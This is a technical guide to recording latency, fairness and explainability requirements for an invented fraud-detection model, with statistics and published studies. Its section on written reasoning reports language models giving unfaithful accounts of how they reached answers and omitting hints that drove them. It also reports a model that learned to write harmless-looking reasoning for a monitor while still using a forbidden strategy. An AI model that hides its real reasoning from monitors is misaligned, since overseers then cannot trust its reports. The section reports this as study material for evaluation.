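The test on two A100 processors does report energy per token, which varied with load. With one request at a time, GPT-OSS 120B used 0.63 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. With two at a time and the same text lengths, it used 0.43, but the average wait for the first token rose from 0.9 to 1.6 seconds. A limit on energy can therefore conflict with a limit on latency. The energy figures probably leave out part of the machine, so a measurement at the wall would have been higher. At the heaviest load listed, they work out to roughly 550 watts, and two such processors can draw about 600 by themselves.

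### A complete entry

The invented shop's entry lists the values in one table and the conditions in another. A dash means that nobody has set a limit, not that someone forgot to fill in the field.

| Quantity (all values invented) | Required value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| p99 latency | At most 100 ms | 70 ms |
| Median and p95 latency | – | 10 ms and 45 ms |
| Throughput within the latency limit | At least 50 payments/s | 70 payments/s |
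| Peak memory | At most 4 GB | 2.6 GB |
| Cost per 1,000 payments | At most $0.02 | $0.01 |
| Energy per payment, at the wall | – | 7.2 J |

| Condition | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model version and test date | Version 3.2, 12 November 2026 |
| Hardware | One server with 16 processor cores and no graphics processor, at $1.80 an hour |
| Precision and batch size | 32-bit numbers, one payment at a time |
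| Load | 50 payments a second at random intervals, 270,000 in total; the throughput test raised the load in steps |
| Input and output | One payment with up to 30 earlier purchases; one verdict |
| Start | Warm; the first request after a restart took 900 ms and is not in the figures |
| Timing | From the checkout's request to the verdict, including the network and input preparation; reasons for declines timed separately |

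## Recording fairness

Two testers who time the invented fraud model in the same way will get nearly the same latency, but they can reach opposite conclusions about its fairness without either making a mistake. They may compare different groups, count different errors or use too few payments. A fairness entry therefore has to state the groups, the error that matters, the measure, the limit, the test data and the uncertainty of the result.

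People disagree about which error matters more. The fraud model can decline a legitimate payment, which mainly hurts the customer, or accept a fraudulent one, which mainly hurts the shop. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same conflict in surveillance, where operators may worry most about missing someone, while the people under surveillance may worry most about false alarms. They recommend that a card list every error rate and explain which ones the developers prioritised. The invented shop prioritised avoiding wrongly declined payments, because an honest customer at a checkout has no easy way to prove their honesty.

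### Four common measures

In these formulas, F = 1 means a payment is fraudulent, and D = 1 means the model declines it. S is the model's fraud score, A and B are the two customer groups, and the vertical bar means "given".

- Demographic parity: P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B). The model declines the same share of all payments in both groups.
- Equal opportunity: P(D = 0 | F = 0, A) = P(D = 0 | F = 0, B). A legitimate payment has the same chance of going through in both groups.
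- Equalized odds: P(D = 1 | F = f, A) = P(D = 1 | F = f, B), for f = 0 and f = 1. The model wrongly declines the same share of legitimate payments in both groups, and it also catches the same share of fraud.
- Calibration: P(F = 1 | S = s, A) = P(F = 1 | S = s, B), for every score s. Among payments with the same score, the same share is fraudulent in both groups.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity because they considered demographic parity seriously flawed. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. If fraud is more common in one group, a model that never made a mistake would violate demographic parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with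 disparate impact*, however, considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where an organisation may want or have to accept equal proportions of each group.

The shop's limit is a version of equal opportunity that tolerates a gap of 0.5 percentage points. The entry should describe this measure in words, because the name alone could mislead a tester. Hardt and colleagues define equal opportunity for the outcome people want, such as getting a loan, and give that outcome the value 1. A fraud model's code often gives fraud the value 1, so software that applies the formula mechanically will compare how much fraud the model catches in each group and ignore wrongly declined payments.

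### Why a card must name its measure

Suppose fraud makes up 10% of payments in group A and 20% in group B. These rates are unrealistically high, but they make the example easy to follow. The model catches 80% of the fraud in each group. Its precision, the share of declined payments that are fraudulent, is also 80% in each.

| Per 1,000 payments (invented) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 100 | 200 |
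| Fraudulent and declined | 80 | 160 |
| Legitimate but declined | 20 | 40 |
| Precision | 80 of 100, or 80% | 160 of 200, or 80% |
| Legitimate payments declined | 20 of 900, or 2.2% | 40 of 800, or 5.0% |

The model is equally good for both groups by two measures, but an honest customer in group B is more than twice as likely to have a payment declined. Chouldechova derived the formula that connects these figures:

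false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate

Here p is the base rate, the share of payments that are fraudulent, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that the model declines. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and detection rate, their false-positive rates must differ unless every decline is correct, and retraining the model can't change that.

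*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. In the shop's example, its three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for fraudulent payments in both groups, and the same average score for legitimate payments in both groups. A model can meet all three only if its predictions are perfect or the groups have equal base rates. It can approximately meet them only if it is close to one of those two cases.

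The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants and found support for both claims. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, ratings that were equally reliable for both groups were bound to have unequal error rates.

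The same thing could be happening in the invented shop. If fraud makes up 1.0% of payments in group A and 1.3% in group B, and the model has a precision of 40% and a detection rate of 80% in both, it will wrongly decline 1.2% of legitimate payments in group A and 1.6% in group B, which are the figures on the shop's card. A data scientist could fairly say that the model works equally well for both groups and that the gap comes from their different fraud rates. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues against equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness.

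A customer in group B could reply that they are honest and are still worse off because of other people's fraud. Both views have merit, and the card should record which one the shop took.

A team can sometimes combine fairness measures by applying them to different outputs. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires calibrated scores and equal error rates in the resulting yes-or-no decisions, which avoids the conflict of requiring both from a single output. The choice of measure also depends on how the output will be used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false-negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to further review, equal false-positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a physician interprets.

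### Testing the fraud model

Suppose the shop tested an early version of its model on 10,000 legitimate payments from group A and 1,000 from group B. The model wrongly declined 200 payments from group A (2.0%) and 30 from group B (3.0%). The gap of 1.0 percentage point is twice the limit, so the product team wants to reject the model.

The standard error of the gap is √(0.02 × 0.98/10,000 + 0.03 × 0.97/1,000), or 0.56 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about −0.1 to 2.1 points. It includes both no gap and a gap four times the 0.5-point limit, so the test doesn't show whether the model meets the requirement.

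More payments from group A would barely narrow the margin of error, because even with an unlimited number, the 1,000 payments from group B would leave it at about 1.06 points either way. For a margin of 0.25 points at a 2% error rate, the shop needs 1.96² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98/0.0025², or about 24,000 legitimate payments per group. With that margin, the shop can confirm that it meets the limit only if the measured gap is at most 0.25 points. The gap of 0.4 points on the shop's card needs a margin of 0.1 points, which takes about 106,000 legitimate payments per group at the card's error rates.

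The shop could have worked this out before testing. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how uneven the results must be for a test to detect unfairness in a group of a given size. In the shop's first test, group B would have needed at least 32 wrongly declined payments for the interval to exclude zero, and at least 38 for it to lie entirely above the limit. No result could have confirmed that the limit was met, because the interval was too wide to fit between −0.5 and 0.5.

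The shop also has to know which payments were legitimate, and it may never find this out for payments it declined. It can run the model on payments from a period when it accepted everything, and wait for customers to report fraud.

Model developers must still decide how to respond to an inconclusive result. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, distinguish four responses: fix the model, collect more data, monitor, or do nothing. They applied their method to 38 audits of benchmark data. With a rule based only on the size of the gap, they would have recommended fixing the model in 32 cases. After also considering uncertainty and group size, they recommended fixing the model in only eight of those cases, collecting more data in 20, and monitoring in four.

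Waiting for certainty can also mean missing real bias. In the paper's simulations, a rule based only on statistical precision missed 45% of the real bias, compared with 16% for the gap-only rule. The paper's own method missed 5%, but it became too cautious when bias was very rare, and the paper does not test it on decisions in live products. The invented shop should collect more payments from group B before release. If the model is already live, staff should also review group B's declines in the meantime.

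### Missing labels and overlapping groups

All of this assumes that the shop knows who belongs to which group, but many companies don't collect that information. Some wrongly believe that a model can't discriminate by a characteristic it never receives. Hardt and colleagues explain that other data can reveal the characteristic. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that language models screening anonymised résumés became biased when a résumé mentioned a college such as Morehouse, where most students are Black.

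Mitchell and colleagues recommend using labels that people give themselves or labels clearly marked as other people's perceptions. Their smile detector used the second kind; annotators judged each celebrity's age and gender from the photograph.

The shop could also guess the group from a postcode, but wrong guesses usually make the gap look smaller. If the two groups are the same size and the shop assigns a random 20% of each to the other, a true gap of 0.8 points will appear as 0.48, and the model will seem to meet the limit. An entry that uses guessed labels should include their estimated error rate.

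Results for single characteristics can hide a problem that affects a combination of them. Suppose the model wrongly declines 3% of legitimate payments from older women and younger men, but 1% from younger women and older men. If the four groups are equally large, the rate is 2% for women, men, older customers and younger customers alike. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others alleged discrimination against Black women. The judges pointed out that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work, but the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

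Groups defined by combining attributes quickly become too small to test. Five age bands, two genders and six regions make 60 groups, and with 95% intervals about three of them would show a "significant" gap by chance even if the model treated all groups alike. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that sampling error can't explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. This is sensible in training because it keeps the model from fitting noise, but it could mislead on a card. The shop's first test would score zero, and a reader might take that for equal treatment. The card should give the raw gap, the interval and the number of payments, and mark small groups as unresolved.

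### Harm that arises in the product

A model can meet its fairness limit even if the product that uses it does not. Suppose the invented checkout lets customers complete a declined payment by entering a code from a text message. This works for 80% of wrongly declined payments in group A, but only 40% in group B, where more customers have foreign phone numbers. The error rate falls from 1.2% to 0.24% in group A and from 1.6% to 0.96% in group B. The gap between the groups therefore grows from 0.4 to 0.72 percentage points, although the model is unchanged.

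The product team has to measure this final gap, because the model team can't see it. Hiring systems have a similar problem. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on summarising résumés and ranking applicants. It found notable bias, especially in the retrieval stage, which selects candidates, so a team that tested only the summaries would miss much of it.

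Some harm appears only across many products. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) examined what happens when employers throughout a labour market rely on language models with similar biases. The share of applicants whom the market systematically excluded ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. One model's card cannot show this market-wide exclusion, but it can name the supplier of the underlying model.

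### Bias benchmarks for language models

A general-purpose language model has no single decision to test, so developers often report its score on a bias benchmark, a standard set of test questions. BBQ, a popular example, contains multiple-choice questions about people from different groups, often with too little information to justify an answer. Such a score is easy to put on a card, but it may not indicate how fairly a product built on the model treats people.

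Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, gave seven models three short tests of gender stereotypes about occupations and three more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for English learners. Choosing the least biased model by the short tests worked no better than choosing at random. The realistic tasks also largely failed to predict each other, so a model that does well on bedtime stories may still be biased when writing language exercises. Seven models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but a product team could hardly rely on such a weak relationship.

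Later studies used other methods and reached similar conclusions. In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) trained three speech models to give stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or neutral answers. The models did so almost perfectly on the benchmark used for training. The behaviour carried over only partly to a second multiple-choice benchmark, and inconsistently to longer tasks such as career advice.

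Even the layout of a question can change a model's fairness score. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models the same questions in 22 formats, for example with lettered or bulleted answers. In the median case, the format explained between 55% and 90% of the variation in a model's score, depending on the measure. Those percentages are less dramatic than they sound, because the only other source of variation was randomness between repeated runs, and with 22 formats and five runs each, chance alone would produce about 19%. The rankings are stronger evidence, because on some measures models moved from one end to the other when the format changed.

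Tang and colleagues propose observing how models behave in conversation, such as whether they give in more readily to a speaker from one group than to one from another. The patterns they found held across benchmarks, which is an improvement, but a product that never debates with its users would still need its own fairness test.

Measured bias also depends on the type of task. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how often seven models chose the stereotypical answer when they answered at all. GPT-5.4-mini chose it every time when picking between groups for a role, but 57% of the time when completing sentences. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models resist stereotypes in obvious tests and reproduce them in subtle ones, but their figures for this model show the opposite pattern. The evidence that bias varies by task is therefore stronger than the evidence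 about which kinds of task increase it.

A model's general quality does not show whether it is fair. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compared 24 models that can grade other models' answers and found practically no correlation between their rank on a standard quality benchmark and the size of their gender bias.

Realistic tests can reveal bias that simple ones miss. Karvonen and Marks told models not to discriminate and gave them résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. The models showed little bias until the researchers added a company description or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

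*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is a good pattern for an entry about one specific use. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applicants each, identical except for names typical of Black or white Americans, and reported every gap with its interval. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points (1.82 to 2.43). Each of the 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. A card therefore can't reuse a fairness result from an earlier model version. The study used a single prompt, and Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that an employer's own instructions could change the gaps.

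A fairness benchmark score mostly predicts the score on the same benchmark in the same format. The card for a general-purpose model can include the score and the exact prompt to help developers compare versions. The required value should apply to a test of the model's actual use.

### Whether a numeric limit invites box-ticking

Critics of numeric limits worry that a team will work on the number and forget the customers. Kumar and colleagues offer some support for this worry. They found that stereotyping was strongest for types of bias with few published benchmarks, such as caste, and suggest that developers work on what benchmarks measure and neglect more serious harm.

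The invented shop's limit is easy to abuse, because the model team could close the gap completely by wrongly declining more payments from group A, which would help nobody. Using the ratio of acceptance rates instead could also make the gap look trivial. In the first test, the model accepted 98% of group A's legitimate payments and 97% of group B's, a ratio of 0.99. That easily satisfies the "80% rule", an American rule of thumb that one group's rate should be at least four-fifths of another's. Yet group B's legitimate payments were one and a half times as likely to be declined as group A's (3.0% against 2.0%).

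Leaving out the limit would make matters worse, because the team would then decide what counts as fair after seeing the results, with a release date approaching. To make the limit harder to abuse, the entry should give both groups' error rates as well as the gap, allow "inconclusive" as a result, and express the limit as a number of people affected. For every 100,000 legitimate payments from group B, a gap of 0.5 points means that the shop wrongly declines payments from 500 more customers. Someone who has to sign that sentence will probably think about it longer than someone who ticks "Fair: yes". But no format can force a team to care, and Chouldechova is right that fairness is a social and ethical concept, which a statistical test can only partly capture.

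### The shop's fairness entry

After the inconclusive first test, the shop collected more payments and tested version 3.2.

| Field | Entry (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Groups | A and B, as customers described themselves in their accounts |
| Error that matters | The model declines a legitimate payment |
| Measure | Equal opportunity: share of legitimate payments declined, group B minus group A |
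| Required value | Between −0.5 and 0.5 percentage points |
| Meaning of the limit | At most 500 additional wrongly declined payments per 100,000 legitimate ones |
| Measured error rates | Group A: 1,440 of 120,000 (1.2%); group B: 1,920 of 120,000 (1.6%) |
| Measured gap | 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.49 |
| Result | Met |
| Other measures, without limits | Precision about 40% and detection rate about 80% in both groups |
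| Test data | Payments from March to May 2026, when the shop accepted every payment; fraud reports up to September |
| Unresolved | Combinations with age and region; customers who gave no group |
| Tested separately | Final gap after the text-message check, by the product team |
| Owner and review date | Head of payments; March 2027, or earlier if the model team retrains the model |

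## Recording explainability

The hypothetical fraud model meets its latency and fairness limits but misses its explainability requirement, because only 98% of its declines come with three stated reasons. That requirement is also the weakest of the three, because it counts the reasons without checking them. A program that attached the same three sentences to every declined payment would score 100%. Practitioners find explainability hard to test, and Puhlfürß and colleagues found that developers often overlook it in real model cards, so teams have few good examples to copy.

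### Explainability and interpretability

Explainability is how well people can get reasons for an output in human terms. Interpretability is how well they can see how the inputs lead to the output. Suppose the fraud model used 12 rules to add points and declined any payment that scored more than 20. A data scientist could work out every decision by hand, so the model would be interpretable, but a customer who learned that the payment had scored 23 still wouldn't know why. Conversely, nobody can follow a large neural network's calculation, but software can attach a sentence to its output, such as "this card was first used today".

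Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the two words interchangeably in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, so an entry should describe what people will receive and not rely on either word.

### What the requirement has to name

A usable requirement specifies who receives the explanation, which output it explains, when it arrives, which decision it should help with, and how to test its quality. In the invented shop, the recipient is a customer service reviewer. When a customer contests a declined payment, the reviewer looks at the three reasons and decides whether to release the payment.

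Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues (2024) arrived at much of this list by trial and error, as described in *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*. Over ten weeks, a sociology student and a computer science student, each with two advisers, tried to write a policy on explaining AI applications. After a week of reading, they went through seven weekly rounds in which the sociology student drafted a policy and the computer science student tried to comply with it for models such as those predicting sepsis, breast cancer or loan defaults. The computer science student often also produced an obviously bad explanation that still met the policy, to expose loopholes.

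The team's first drafts gave no purpose and included vague requests, such as one for the "confidence" of each output. The computer science student couldn't tell whether this meant the model's own score, the explanation tool's score or overall accuracy. A later draft referred to "industry best practices", but the field has no agreed ones, and the team eventually dropped the term. One draft also limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type, which left too little room. Once the team removed the limit, the explanations became longer but easier to understand.

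Some disagreements came from purposes that nobody had written down. An early explanation of a heart disease prediction listed age and sex as the key factors. The policy side preferred a later chart that also showed cholesterol, because a patient can do something about cholesterol. In the sixth week, the team realised that a chart can't be proof that its readers understand it, and began to treat user studies as important evidence. However, the draft from the seventh week didn't require any evidence that the explanations worked.

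The experiment involved one pair of students, public datasets and no real product, and the team judged its own drafts. Nahar and colleagues rightly suggest treating their nine observations as hypotheses. But deliberately writing a bad explanation takes little effort, and any team can test its own requirement this way before approving it.

Naming the audience doesn't ensure that developers will write for it. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, had 194 graduate students, most with some data science experience, explain a screening device for diabetic eye disease. In the first experiment, 124 students each received one of six policies. The policies differed in length and stated purpose, but these differences had little effect. In the second, the other 70 were graded on compliance and knew they were writing for nurses and patients.

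Compliance rose on most points, but the explanations hardly improved. In the first experiment, 88% of the explanations for patients required knowledge of machine learning, compared with 86% in the second. Grading clearly reduced only one problem, explanations that ignored how people would use the device. The two groups took the course in different semesters, so grading may not account for all of that improvement. The better explanations told patients what the result meant and what to do next.

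Tjaden's *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (2025), an early report on the first experiment, also reports that students tended to say they had complied even when they hadn't. A developer's claim of compliance is therefore poor evidence for this entry.

### Explainability Fact Sheets

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) provides the most detailed existing template. Its 36 items describe an explanation method, not a model. The paper includes a completed sheet for LIME, a popular method that explains one prediction at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, gets the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, making copies close to the original count more. The linear model's weights show which parts of the input pushed the prediction up or down.

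| Dimension | What its items cover | In the LIME sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Functional (9 items) | Learning task; problem type; whether the method explains data, models or predictions; scope; computing cost; compatible models and inputs; whether the method is built in or added afterwards; caveats | Explains single predictions; added afterwards to almost any model |
| Operational (10) | Kind and form of explanation; interaction; terms used; transparency needed; audience; purpose; causality; cost in accuracy; sources | Static charts; readers of tabular data need to know the subject but not machine learning; not causal |
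| Usability (11) | Soundness; completeness; context; interactivity; whether people can act on it; order in time; fit with what they know; novelty; complexity; personalisation; brevity | Holds for one prediction only; can't adapt to the reader |
| Safety (4) | Leaked information; misuse; consistency and stability; quality when the model is unsure | Possibly unstable, because the altered copies are random |
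| Validation (2) | User studies; synthetic experiments | Three of each |

The amount of computing a method needs, one of the functional items, could rule it out. At 50 payments a second, the invented shop declines about one payment a second. If LIME makes 1,000 copies of each declined payment, the fraud model has to score another 1,000 payments a second, and the shop's machine can handle at most 116. The shop therefore works out the reasons on a second, faster server and sends them after the verdict.

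The operational items include the audience and the purpose, which also proved essential in the policy experiment, and whether an explanation is causal. LIME may show that a new delivery address raised a fraud score, but a reviewer shouldn't conclude that changing address causes customers to commit fraud.

Like "performance", the usability terms "sound" and "complete" can mean different things. Sokol and Flach call an explanation sound if it is true to the model, and complete if it also holds for similar cases. Barez and colleagues call reasoning sound if it is logically correct, and complete if it leaves out no important cause. If a requirement uses "sound and complete" without defining the terms, two teams could test explanations for different properties.

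The safety of explanations matters more for a fraud model than for most others, because some of the people who ask for one are fraudsters. A customer who reads that the shop declined a first order because it was above $500 knows to order for $490 next time. The shop shows the full reasons to its reviewers and gives customers a general explanation without thresholds.

Sokol and Flach accept both studies with people and experiments with simulated users or data as validation. One of the LIME studies tested whether people could use explanations to choose the better of two models. That test is useful to a data scientist, but it doesn't show that a reviewer can recognise a wrongly declined payment. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) found that researchers seldom design explanation methods for a defined use or evaluate them enough in real settings.

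Sokol and Flach admit that a full sheet takes a lot of work, and they let people use as little of it as they like. The shop needs about six of the 36 items (audience, purpose, soundness, stability, misuse and user studies). The template has no field for a required value, so the shop has to add the limits itself.

### Testing the three reasons

Suppose the explanation for a declined payment lists three reasons: the customer registered the card today, the delivery address is new, and the order is five times the customer's usual amount. To test fidelity, or how accurately the reasons reflect the model's behavior, a tester replaces these three inputs with ordinary values and runs the model again. If the reasons are correct, the model should now accept the payment. *Position* (2026) describes a similar test for language models, in which a tester changes the factors listed as decisive in an explanation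 and checks whether the model behaves as the explanation implies.

For comparison, the tester also replaces three other inputs chosen at random. In the invented results, replacing the named inputs changes the verdict for 930 of 1,000 declines, which meets the shop's 90% minimum, and replacing the random inputs changes it for 110. The replacement values must be plausible, because the model's verdict on an impossible payment has no clear meaning. For example, a card registered last year might be impossible with a customer account opened today.

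Stability is simpler to test. For each of 1,000 declines, the tester runs LIME again with new random copies and checks whether it gives the same three reasons, in any order. The shop requires a match in at least 95% of cases and gets 97.1%. Without this requirement, two reviewers could look at the same payment and see different reasons.

A developer can easily make an unstable method pass by fixing the seed, the starting value a computer uses to generate random numbers. With a fixed seed, LIME makes the same copies every time. Sokol and Flach mention this as a way to get consistent explanations, but the reasons still depend on which copies that seed produced, and another seed might give different reasons. The tester therefore has to change the seed between runs.

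An explanation can also be stable with every seed and still be false. The shop's result is 98% because, in 2% of declines, one of the three most influential inputs is the customer's postcode. The software that words the reasons has no phrase for it, so the reviewer sees only two. A developer could raise the result to 100% in an afternoon by having the software print the fourth input instead. The reasons would be the same on every run, and each would be true of the payment, but the reviewer would never learn that the postcode led to the decline. Since a postcode can reveal which group a customer belongs to, it is probably the reason the shop most needs to see. The fidelity test could catch the substitution, but only if the tester reports those declines separately, because they are too few to pull the overall result below 90%.

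Neither test shows whether the reasons help anyone. To find out, the shop uses payments from the months when it accepted everything, because it knows which of those were fraudulent. It takes 2,000 that the model would have declined and has reviewers decide which to release, showing them the reasons for only a random half.

| Payments released (invented) | Without reasons | With reasons | Difference (95% interval) |
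|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 360 of 600 (60%) | 432 of 600 (72%) | 12 points (6.7 to 17.3) |
| Fraudulent | 80 of 400 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 0 points (−5.5 to 5.5) |

The shop needs both rows, because a reviewer who released everything would get a perfect score in the first. The shop requires reviewers to release at least 5 percentage points more of the legitimate payments and at most 2 points more of the fraudulent ones. The first result is clear, but the second is inconclusive. To narrow the second result's margin to 2 points, the shop would need about 3,100 fraudulent payments in each half. At two minutes per decision, the whole test would take more than 500 hours. The intervals are also slightly too narrow, because each reviewer's habits affect all of the many payments they judge.

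People tend to believe a claim more once they have seen an explanation for it, according to research that Sokol and Flach cite. The shop could therefore show a third group of reviewers reasons copied from a different payment. If this group did as well as the group with the real reasons, the content of the reasons would not explain the improvement. The shop can automate the fidelity and stability tests and run them whenever it retrains the model, but it can probably afford the reviewer test only once a year.

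### Written reasoning from language models

Having a language model screen the payments and write down its reasons may not replace this work, because those reasons may not describe what produced the answer. Many language models already write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text may also fail to describe what produced the answer, even though it reads like an explanation.

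Barez and colleagues describe how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers could see in its internal activity that it partly used a stored pattern for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When they asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

Researchers usually test this without looking inside the model. They put a hint in the question, such as "the answer is C", choose cases where the hint changes the answer, and count how often the written reasoning mentions it. In one study that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning. The two results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the rate depends on the test. These models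 date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

*Lie to Me* (2026) also cites a comparison in which reasoning models were much more faithful than other models, though the comparison used only one kind of hint. Some researchers think hint tests exaggerate the problem. But a high score doesn't prove faithfulness, because a model that mentions the hint may leave out something else.

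Whether written reasoning is faithful also depends on the type of task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into written reasoning to see whether the rest of the text followed them, and found that task difficulty affects whether the reasoning influences the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, and that models often keep writing long after they have reached an answer. The reasoning given for a verdict on a card payment is probably less likely to be faithful, since a model may be able to reach the verdict in one step and write the reasons afterwards.

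Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still using the forbidden strategy. Rewarding a fraud model for reasons that reviewers like could have a similar effect. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports signs that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. The research used two imperfect proxies, but it is a good reason to repeat the test for every version.

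Barez and colleagues want developers to keep written reasoning, because it helps people communicate with a model and monitor it, but they ask for a test result next to any claim that it explains the model. So a card should replace "the model explains its decisions" with a statement such as "The model writes a rationale with every decline. In a test of 500 payments with a planted decisive factor, the rationale mentioned the factor in 310 (62%)."

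### Interpretable models instead of added explanations

Barez and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's argument that people making high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Such an explanation comes from a second model, which can be wrong about the first. If the fraud model were a short list of rules, the rules that declined a payment would be the explanation, and Sokol and Flach's soundness item would no longer apply.

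The usual objection to simpler models is that they perform worse. Interpretable language models are still impractical because, according to Barez and colleagues, they would have to be much larger than ordinary ones to match their abilities. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) makes a more general argument, using a mathematical model of a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about a company's algorithm. In this model, allowing only fully transparent algorithms is inefficient as long as the conflict of interest between regulator and company is small compared with the uncertainty about the facts. Audits afterwards can do better, depending on their design. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* finds that tools for managing explainability in lending models "hold promise", but this falls well short of showing that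 they work for every lender.

A team can measure how much more fraud a simpler payment-screening model would miss. Suppose the invented shop trains a model with 12 rules that wrongly declines as many customers as the current one but catches 78% of fraud instead of 80%. With about 1,150 fraudulent payments in every 100,000 payments, it would miss 23 more of them. The shop can compare that loss with the price of a second server and a yearly reviewer test, and for small orders the rules might well be the better choice. The rules would still need the reviewer test, because people can misread a simple model too. For example, the weights in a linear model are misleading unless its inputs are on the same scale.

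### The shop's explainability entry

The shop kept its current model and recorded the following.

| Field | Entry (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Output explained | Each declined payment |
| Recipient | Customer service reviewers, who know payments but not machine learning |
| Decision it supports | Whether to release a payment when the customer contests the decline |
| Timing | On the reviewer's screen within one minute of the decline |
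| Method | LIME with 1,000 altered copies per payment, added after training |
| Shown to customers | One general sentence, without thresholds |
| Known gap | No wording for postcode; the software must leave the reason blank and not replace it |
| Model version | 3.2; fidelity and stability tests repeated after every retraining |
| Owner and review date | Head of customer service; March 2027 |

| Test (all values invented) | Required value | Measured value | Result |
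|---|---|---|---|
| Declines with three stated reasons | 100% | 98% | Not met |
| Verdict changes when ordinary values replace the named inputs | At least 90% | 93% | Met |
| Same three reasons on a repeated run with a new seed | At least 95% | 97.1% | Met |
| Additional legitimate payments released by reviewers with reasons | At least 5 points | 12 points (6.7 to 17.3) | Met |
| Additional fraudulent payments released by reviewers with reasons | At most 2 points | 0 points (−5.5 to 5.5) | Inconclusive |

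## Agreeing on the requirements, testing them and deciding on release

Version 3.2 of the invented shop's fraud model does not meet its requirement for stated reasons, and the test with reviewers left one question unanswered. Someone has to decide whether such results are good enough. Suppose the model team has trained three candidates to replace version 3.2, each better than the others in some respect.

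MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, pronounced "melt"), the tool that contains the Negotiation Card, includes a procedure for such decisions. The US Army and Carnegie Mellon University developed MLTE together. In the conference slides *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models*, Lewis (2024) describes another problem that led to MLTE, besides the missing requirements: the software engineers who received models had no idea how to test them.

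### Two negotiations and two rounds of tests

| Step | What happens | In the invented shop |
|---|---|---|
| First negotiation | Product owners, software engineers, data scientists and others agree on goals and start the Negotiation Card | A new model must catch more than the 80% of fraud that version 3.2 catches |
| Testing inside the model team | The team runs a few tests and keeps improving the model until it beats the agreed baseline | Three candidates beat 80% |
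| Second negotiation | Everyone agrees on requirements beyond accuracy, worded as scenarios | The teams confirm the limits on latency, fairness, reasons and cost |
| Testing against the product's needs | The team runs a much longer set of tests | The candidates screen 50 payments a second on the shop's own server |
| Report | The tool combines the results with the agreed requirements, and the stakeholders decide | The shop chooses a candidate |

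Maffey and colleagues included two negotiations because performance goals often change while a team explores what a model can do. In their 2023 version, the first negotiation covers only accuracy, so a team may waste weeks improving a model that is far too slow. MLTE now describes negotiation as continuous, and the first meeting also covers the deployment environment and the available data.

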